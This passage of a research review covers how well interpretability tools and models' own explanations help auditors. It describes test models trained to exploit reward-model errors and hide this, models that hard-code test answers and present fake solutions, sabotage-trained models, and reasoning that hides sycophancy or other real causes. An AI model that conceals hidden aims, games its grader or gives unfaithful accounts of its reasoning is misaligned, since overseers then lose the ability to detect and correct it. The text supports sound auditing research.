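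A defender of NLAs could reply that they help an auditor decide which guess to pursue. In the Russian transcript, the early references to Russian suggested that the cause was more likely a fault in training than a reaction to the word "vodka". Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs did not help an agent predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, which is evidence against the claim that NLAs help auditors choose between guesses in general. But that experiment did not cover causes in the training data, so it leaves open whether an NLA is useful in cases like the Russian one.

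The better reply is that an NLA can be run on thousands of transcripts to look for unexpected themes, whereas a person can ask for guesses about a strange answer only after someone has noticed it. Karvonen and colleagues accept this as a real use, but they point out that auditors already suspect evaluation awareness before they begin, so an NLA that finds it confirms a hypothesis rather than generating one. For a developer preparing a release, though, the confirmation may be the useful part. Any auditor could guess that Opus 4.6 might recognise some of its tests, but would not know from that guess which of the 16 evaluations to rewrite first.

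## Finding planted faults and predicting ordinary behaviour

Researchers have used two kinds of test to measure how much explanations of a model's internals help. In an auditing game, they train a fault into a model on purpose, and an investigator has to find it. In a prediction test, they start from something odd that a model already does and ask whether a particular edit to the prompt would change it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text, help in the auditing game but not in the prediction test.

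### A model that exploits its own grader

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) introduced the model used in the best-known auditing game. The model has a hidden aim of exploiting errors in reward models, which are commonly used in training to score answers by how much people would probably like them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

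*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden aim in the original game. People can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so later experiments use AI agents. The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) won 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Ten independent runs at 13% would produce at least one correct report about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to pick it out from the wrong ones.

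Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agent different combinations of tools. It could always talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it did not know about the game. This was sensible, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent doing a different kind of analysis could reproduce published answers from memory or by informed guessing.

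To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Noticing a habit, such as the chocolate, was not enough. Anthropic's paper gives success rates only for agents without training data and describes the other results in words.

| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | 12–15% |
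| Pretraining documents only | Search alone did well | No benefit |
| All training data | Worse than with pretraining documents only | Higher success rate |

In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and ran the NLA on the answer. The NLA's text described the chocolate as an example of "known reward model biases". SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

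Agents given only the pretraining documents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents given all the training data did worse because they expected the fault to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. A developer has its own training data, so a better search strategy might have helped it more than the NLA. Anthropic replies that harmful data may be extremely rare, or that no specific data may be responsible, and that a search would find nothing in either case.

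The comparison without training data also favours NLAs somewhat. An agent that can only talk to the model has little chance of showing what the model knows, because the model has learned to hide it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable, since such evidence can be good, but it means a rate under 3% partly reflects how the researchers defined winning.

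They also trained the NLA to read a layer just before the middle of this model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model biases. NLAs trained to read a layer two thirds of the way through, the depth used in most of the other Claude experiments, often mentioned particular habits but did not mention reward models. An auditor with a new model would not know which layer to read, and might have to train several NLAs at considerable expense.

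### What a 13% success rate is worth

These success rates are low for an audit meant to decide a release. Suppose again that 10% of models have a serious fault, that shipping a sound model gains 10, and that shipping a faulty one loses 100. If an audit flags 13% of faulty models and a share f of sound ones, shipping the models that pass is worth

0.9 × (1 − f) × 10 − 0.1 × 0.87 × 100 = 0.3 − 9f.

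This beats holding every model back only if f is below about 3.3%. The experiment did not measure f, because every run investigated the same faulty model. Unlike a developer preparing a release, the agents also knew that the model had a fault, because they were told to find the root cause of its misalignment.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because an agent that misses the root cause might still discover that the model avoids recommending doctors, and that alone would be reason not to deploy it. But NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed to reward-model bias.

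That connection is more useful for repairing a model than for deciding whether it is faulty. A developer who knows only about the chocolate might train the model to leave it out of recipes and consider the problem solved. One who knows the root cause would look for the other preferences in the invented study and remove the documents that describe it. Knowing the root cause could also affect the decision to release a model if the behaviours found so far seemed harmless, because it would suggest that worse ones remained.

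### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Auditing a single faulty model gives only weak evidence about auditing in general. AuditBench contains 56 faulty models, made by training each of 14 behaviours into the open model Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is writing the expected test answers into a program that cannot solve the problem, then presenting it as a complete solution.

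Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

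The agent won 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them examined the model's internals. They used another language model to write many varied prompts, and the agent read the faulty model's responses. In the most successful version, the faulty model continued raw text instead of answering as a chatbot.

The benchmark did not include NLAs, but it included activation oracles, SAEs and other tools that use a model's internals. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the weaker training. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage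 points.

The size of the uplift also depends on the comparison. In one set of runs, the model was sceptical about laws to regulate AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with an activation oracle. Both tools improved greatly on conversation alone, but the agent also found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two of the tools that wrote varied prompts, and a deployer could use a similar method without access to the model's activations.

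The agents sometimes failed even when a tool gave them relevant information, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. In the model that wrote test answers into its programs, SAE features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check whether the model was faking its solutions. Other tools misled the agents. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered model often admitted to faults it did not have.

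### The randomNum error and how CHIVE investigated it

Auditing games cannot show whether the same tools explain behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues therefore built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and investigates it in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.
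2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually 10 to 15 times. The model gives 30 new answers after each edit, and another model applies the same yes-or-no question to them.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

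One behaviour was a mistake by Gemma-3-27B about a short piece of code. The code defined a function called randomNum, with two parameters named max and min:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, without changing what the code did, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

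The agent's other edits showed that the two names worked together.

| Version of the prompt | Answers with the wrong range | Change in points | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% | – | – |
| Renamed a and b | 3% | −83 | True |
| Renamed a and min | 17% | −70 | True |
| Renamed max and offset | 7% | −80 | True |
| Renamed upper and lower | 57% | −30 | Not used |
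| Request to find bugs added | 43% | −43 | Not used |
| Comment explaining the parameters added | 73% | −13 | False |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% | +7 | False |

The last column applies the rules for the prediction test. Each claim is that an edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. They left out claims with changes in between. With 30 answers per prompt, chance alone can easily shift the difference between two rates by about 13 points, so many labels near 30 points would otherwise be wrong.

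The false claims are plausible. The agent tested them because they seemed like possible causes, and a programmer might well expect a comment explaining the parameters to prevent the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and edits whose effects did not recur when they repeated the experiment. An investigation cost about $1.90. The researchers also used CHIVE to train models to predict their own behaviour, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used it to produce training data from another model.

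### Three tools and no uplift

In the prediction test, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that a claim was true, first from the transcript alone as a baseline, and then with help from an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE. It used one tool at a time, with up to five calls per claim. In each call to the activation oracle, it could ask one question about part of the transcript. Each call to the NLA returned explanations for up to 32 tokens, so the model could read explanations for up to 160 tokens per claim. Each call to the SAE returned the labels of the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens.

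Opus could not run the edit or change the activations, because either would mean doing the experiment instead of predicting its result. The table compares Opus with two other predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

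| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and the NLA made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, even when it reasoned in writing before answering. Karvonen and colleagues tried raising and lowering the number of tool calls and the number of tokens per call, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. None of these changes made the tools help.

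The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The NLA changed the predictor's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. These changes lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case from an earlier run, the NLA's explanations improved a prediction. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot write text. The edit added a requirement that the chatbot reply in natural language. The explanations never distinguished models that can write from those that cannot, so the predictor inferred that the edit would not help. It lowered its probability that the edit would help from 0.50 to 0.25, which was the right direction.

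In another case, the NLA's text misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the video-streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. The NLA's text described the model as listing famous streamers. xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. The predictor had answered correctly from the transcript alone.

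NLA explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A judge examined 479 claims for which the edit did change the behaviour, and found that the NLA's text stated the causal link for only three (0.6%). The share was 1.2% when the judge read explanations for every token instead of only those the predictor had chosen.

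Weaker clues were more common. The judge found some support for the proposed cause in 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the explanations contained some information. But the predictor could already infer nearly all of this from the transcript, and adding the clues to its transcript-only prediction improved the score by 0.001.

### Why planted faults are easier to read

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the cause lies. A planted fault adds something to the activations that is unrelated to the prompt. A request for an omelette recipe has nothing to do with reward models, so if the NLA's text mentions them, an auditor has good reason to investigate. The same strategy works on models trained to conceal a secret word, where the auditor looks for concepts that are active just before the model answers but absent from the conversation.

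The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt. In the randomNum case, an auditor would expect the activations to represent the names max and min, because the model has just read them. Finding those names in an explanation does not show that they caused the mistake. The auditor needs to know which parts of the prompt mattered, and the explanations rarely include this.

One of the NLA's successes in CHIVE fits this account. A user pasted in code recovered from a finished program, and Gemma wrongly said that an odd expression was there to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's text repeated this idea throughout and did not mention how the user had obtained the code. This suggested that Gemma had memorised the association, which led the predictor to switch to the correct answer. As with a planted fault, much of the cause was in the model's training rather than the prompt.

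However, the two experiments also set different tasks. The auditing agent has to think of the fault, whereas the CHIVE predictor is given a possible cause and only has to judge it. A tool that suggests ideas could do well in the first task and badly in the second, even if both used the same model. The auditing agent can also follow up a suggestion by talking to the model, which the predictor may not do. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the predictor edits to test on models with planted faults. If the NLA helped there, the origin of the fault would probably explain why the two experiments had different results.

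### How the fault was planted

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that planting a fault can make it unusually easy to find. It covers 33 chatbots and similar models that had received further training on one narrow subject. The average difference between a model's activations before and after this further training revealed the subject, even when measured on the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the difference was associated with words such as "culinary".

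An agent that received this information and could question the model five times identified the broad subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that lacked the information but could ask 50 questions. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training data, their agents could no longer reliably identify the subject.

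The training method matters even when the resulting behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models, each with one of three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the seven training methods they used so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Behavioural tests would therefore find little difference between these models.

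Activation oracles correctly identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained by these methods. The rate fell to 16.3% when a model of a different design learned the habit from the outputs of one of these models. It averaged 10.8% for models that acquired the habit during a normal stage of training, with the relevant examples mixed into the usual data. This kind of training is probably closer to how a developer would introduce a fault by accident.

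Mixed training does not always make faults harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues also tried adding unrelated examples to the narrow training. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the habit became substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and stayed about as easy in four. They used models with only about a billion parameters and did not test NLAs. Still, a developer should not expect a tool's success rate on one planted fault to apply to another, let alone to a fault that arose naturally.

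Many of these methods also compare a model with an earlier version that lacks the fault. A developer who has just fine-tuned a model can do this, but if the fault arose gradually during months of training, there may be no clean version to compare with. A deployer may have access only to the finished model.

### Which experiment is closer to a release decision

The auditor's task in the auditing game is closer to a release decision, because developers don't have a list of faults and their possible causes before a release. Discovering a hidden aim to exploit graders could also stop a release, whereas discovering Gemma's mistake about a random-number function would not. If auditors can find such an aim by reading NLA text, that matters even if NLAs are useless for explaining small errors.

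CHIVE examines faults that are closer to those in deployment. They arise from ordinary training and appear in real conversations, and the developer did not choose them for an experiment. Someone who expects most failures after release to be of this kind could reasonably give CHIVE more weight. But its pipeline excludes behaviours that occur in fewer than 30% of answers, and developers often worry most about rare ones.

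Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge, as a limitation of their own test, that anyone who can use the model can run the edit and see what happens, so nobody needs a tool to predict the result. A developer who wanted to know why Gemma misread the code would rename the parameters. CHIVE measures uplift over reading a transcript. That is the right comparison for judging what the tools add, but a poor guide to what a developer would do in practice.

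They regard the test as a substitute for harder cases, where no simple edit can give the answer. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test, but editing the prompt to look more realistic may change other things that affect the behaviour. If NLAs cannot identify a cause when researchers can check the answer, there is reason to trust them less when nobody can check. This does not prove that they fail in the harder cases, which may depend more on what the model represents about its situation and less on details of the prompt.

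Karvonen and colleagues also tested only tools that read activations. They suggest that finding the missing causal links might require examining the model's weights or the connections between its parts, or that the links might be in the activations but require better tools to extract. They do not know how accurate a perfect tool could be, because some results may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

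I would give more weight to the auditing game when deciding whether to include an NLA in a search for hidden aims, and to CHIVE when deciding whether to believe the NLA's account of a particular behaviour.

 

A third experiment is the most like a real release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Unlike the auditing game with NLAs, this test included harmless models, so it could have revealed false alarms.

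However, the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, which makes them easier to catch than the model that exploits its grader. The test also measured the audit as a whole, so we can't tell how much any explanation contributed. It covered only five models. At the usual 95% confidence level, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing both of the other models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

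## What models say about their own answers

Most deployers cannot see a model's activations, but anyone who can use a model can ask it why it gave an answer. Asking takes almost no effort, and the reply is in the terms of the task.

A model can explain an answer beforehand, by writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning), or afterward, by justifying the answer it gave. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found no clear difference in how well the two kinds of explanation let a reader predict GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers, even though chain of thought sounds more trustworthy because the steps are already written when the model answers.

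### Early doubts

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's detailed reasons for an answer can leave out what decided it. In their experiment, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on the next question, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in the models' reasoning, which supported whichever answer they had chosen.

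Newer models did somewhat better. When researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, the prompt posed a trigonometry problem and suggested the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps that ended in 4, but researchers who examined its internals found that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

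Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 research papers that mention chain of thought in their abstracts. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the reasoning being faithful. 3.1% relied on the reasoning for safety, for instance to argue that a system was safe enough to deploy.

Tests with planted hints are good at exposing unfaithful explanations but provide little evidence of how useful ordinary ones are. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests become less informative as models improve, because fewer models fall for the hints. They quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledges having no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A developer preparing a release could therefore read a model's reasoning but had no good way to decide how much to trust it.

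*Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested more directly whether a model's explanation predicts its answers to related questions. GPT-4 said that it would be hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said that it was not. The explanation was reasonable and factually correct, but it would still mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers the related question.

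On yes-or-no questions like these, readers' inferences from GPT-4's explanations matched its answers 81% to 84% of the time. The figure fell from 83% to 38% when models had to defend the answer they had rejected, so the test can distinguish better explanations from worse ones. But how plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.012) with how well it predicted the model's answers. The experiment also didn't test readers without explanations, so it did not measure how much the explanations improved their predictions.

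### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues made this comparison for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They used records from seven public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For example, a model reads a short description of a patient, classifies the patient as having heart disease or not, and explains its answer. The researchers then find another patient in the same dataset who differs in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol. Five other models predict the first model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

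The study did this for 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the changed cases came from real records, which avoided the medically impossible patients that automatic editing can produce.

Their measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG). If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it, then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. The table has two other invented cases.

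| Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79% | 9 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 93% | 3 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 67% | −3 | −0.1 |

A deployer should also look at the gain in percentage points, since an NSG of 0.3 could mean nine fewer errors per hundred predictions or only three. Both numbers are net figures, so nine fewer errors could mean that the explanations corrected nine predictions and made none wrong, or corrected 15 and made six wrong.

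On average, explanations from all 18 models helped predict the models' answers. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and prediction accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The NSG also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved an NSG of 35.6%, but even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%.

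Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues report the share of such explanations for ten models, and it ranges from 5.8% to 15.1%. The share was highest for very small models and around 7% for the leading models.

In a traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect it to continue straight when the men and women changed places, but it swerved and hit the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have affected the results, but a deployer who saw only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the victims'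 sex affected the choice.

Most misleading explanations did not seem to hide a social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the changed case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in sex, race or age. The models seem to have had the most trouble describing how they used information relevant to the task.

It is less clear whether explanations help with open-ended work. Karvonen and colleagues tested self-explanations of odd behaviours that CHIVE had found in two Qwen models. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five reader models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers suggest that the difference from Mayne's result may come from the tasks. A model can probably identify which of eight facts about a patient it relied on more easily than it can explain why it misread a piece of code.

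### People gain less than model judges

The predictors in Mayne's experiment were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models as predictors in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers and changed each one in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the versions, and the other four followed linguistic rules, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

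Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer changed versions of questions, first after seeing only its answer to the original question and then after also seeing its explanation. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy improved most on questions with an added fact, from 76% to 82%, and fell from 56% to 54% on questions that GPT-3.5 had written.

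The participants' written reasons help explain the small gain. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, GPT-4 mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to correctly predict GPT-4's answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that was unrelated to the model's next answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to wrongly predict that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

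Explanations helped model judges far more than people, raising a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted well from the original answer alone. The judges could decline to guess if they thought the answer could not be inferred, so part of their gain may come from declining less often.

The model judge agreed with people only about 60% of the time on the questions that people answered, so Mayne's gains may not carry over to human readers. A hospital that plans to show explanations to doctors would have to test them with doctors, while a company that plans to have another model read them could test them with that model.

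### Training models to explain themselves

Models that explain themselves poorly by default might improve with training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to say how a hint affected the original model's answers. They gave the original model multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A", removed the hint, and recorded whether the answer changed and what it became. They then trained a copy to report both.

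Before training, Qwen got both right only 8.9% of the time. The questions were selected so that the hint changed about half of the answers, but Qwen said its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases. After training, it was right 83.4% of the time on new questions.

Training a model to explain its behaviour may also change that behaviour, which would make the training examples out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the explanations can still match the new behaviour if training includes a penalty that keeps the model's answers close to the original ones. Some answers still changed. When the new behaviour disagreed with the old examples, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases involving hints, 82% involving moral judgements and 63% involving refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

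The explanations again changed along with the behaviour when the researchers added other training, such as empathetic conversations that make models more inclined to flatter users. The researchers had not updated the examples of explanations. A developer could therefore ask a model after each stage of training whether a user's opinion now affects its answers more. But each model learned to explain only one kind of cue, which the researchers had chosen in advance, and a developer who already knows the cue can simply remove it.

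Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model to write a chain of thought that helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. Training favours reasoning that leads to correct predictions. When the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it to state what influenced the answer.

In one example, a user admits eating a donut that their husband was saving, asks whether this was wrong, and says they think it was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, reasoned that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it reasoned that the behaviour was unacceptable, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered no. The model still flattered the user, but a program that monitored its reasoning could now detect the flattery.

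In tests with planted cues, this training raised a monitor's score by about 35 points. The score is the geometric mean of the rate at which the monitor catches cues that changed the answer and the rate at which it clears cues that did not. On one dataset, the monitor caught 12% of influential cues before the training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

The gains were much smaller outside this setting. Predictions improved by only about two points on general variations of a question, and on two of four datasets they improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning had become more informative. For cues that argued against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, the monitor's score rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between planted cues and general variations. A developer who reported only the 35-point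 gain would lead deployers to overestimate the improvement.

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to train models on more varied behaviour. They first taught Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on prompts from a new source and on planted hints, which this training did not include. On the CHIVE cases, they predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same transcripts.

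The researchers also trained both models to write open-ended explanations of why they had behaved as they did, which would be more useful to someone who does not already suspect a cause. These explanations helped weak readers predict the models' behavior but made strong readers less accurate. The models had learned to name specific causes confidently, but the causes were often wrong. Strong readers could already predict well from the transcript, so they had more accuracy to lose by believing a false explanation.

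In a test on moral questions, the model agreed with the user's stated opinion about who was at fault. The table shows how often its explanation attributed the verdict to that opinion.

| Who wrote the explanation | When the opinion changed the verdict | When it made little or no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
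| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside reader | 100% | 100% |

Training the smaller model mostly taught it to cite the user's opinion as the reason for its answer every time. A developer who tested only cases in which the opinion mattered would have seen an improvement from 1% to 84% and concluded that the training had worked. The larger model learned, to some extent, to distinguish these cases from those in which the opinion didn't matter, which Opus could not do at all here.

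### Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer

A model's account of its own answers would be especially valuable if it drew on information that no outside observer could get from the model's behaviour. Researchers call this privileged access. They usually test for it by training the model and a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model learns to predict that behaviour better than the second does, it probably has some privileged access.

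Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples of how hints affected Qwen's answers. Qwen was right about these effects 83.4% of the time, and Llama 58.1%. One likely reason is that the trained copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would say without the hint by answering the question itself, whereas Llama has to learn how Qwen tends to answer. Guo and colleagues provide some support for this in *Introspective Coupling*. They replaced activations at many points inside the trained model and found that changes that affected its answer usually affected its explanation in the same way, with a correlation of 0.89.

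A similar model may also have this kind of knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe Llama-3.1-8B's SAE features, the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while a Qwen model did worse. They attribute Llama-3-8B's advantage over Qwen to how similar its activations are to Llama-3.1-8B's.

Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access without any training by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations had a higher NSG in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models, so the replacements provided nearly nine tenths of the benefit.

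Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same two models Li used, to predict both themselves and each other on CHIVE's more varied cases. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that on varied tasks a model needs far more examples to learn its general habits before any private information helps. Binder and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that models could predict some of their own outputs better than another model could, but had no such advantage with hints.

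The evidence favours modest privileged access, strongest when a model only has to predict how it would answer a slightly different question. Predicting its answers is not the same as observing its own reasoning, and Guo and colleagues explicitly make no claim that models do the latter. For many purposes, a deployer could ask a stronger outside model for an explanation and lose little, while avoiding reliance on a suspect model's account of itself. None of these experiments tested a model with a reason to mislead, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for one.

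### Using an explanation that is sometimes wrong

In Mayne's experiment, 7% of the leading models' explanations were misleading. At that rate, if a lender asked a model to explain 1,000 loan decisions, about 70 explanations would give a loan officer the wrong idea of how the model treats similar applicants, and the officer could not tell which ones by reading them carefully.

The lender could instead treat each explanation as a prediction and test it before adopting the model. If the explanation for a rejection is that the applicant had been in their job for only three months, the lender can change this to three years and resubmit the application, which takes a few seconds. Li and colleagues likewise say that people must check models' accounts of themselves against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

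Such tests are worse at detecting the influence of factors that an explanation leaves out. The explanation for the applicant's rejection gives the lender no reason to vary sex or postcode, so the lender also needs its own list of factors to test. The lender might even find most faults with that list alone. None of these studies measured whether explanations lead to better tests than a standard checklist, so they don't show how much explanations would help with this decision.

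The number of tests matters too. If the lender checks 60 explanations and all of them pass, the true rate of misleading ones could still be as high as about 5%. If some fail, it may be more useful to know which ones than how many. For example, if explanations fail mainly for applicants with unusual qualifications, the lender could send those applications to a person and use the model for the rest.

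## Experiments in which people judged whether a model was ready to use

After checking a sample of explanations, the lender still has to approve or reject the whole model. Few experiments have asked people to make this kind of decision, and the best known gave them pictures or charts instead of sentences. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people or AI reviewers to approve or reject a model based on explanations in ordinary prose. The older experiments are the best guide to how such a test could work, partly because the comparisons they left out suggest what a new test should include.

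### A classifier that detected snow

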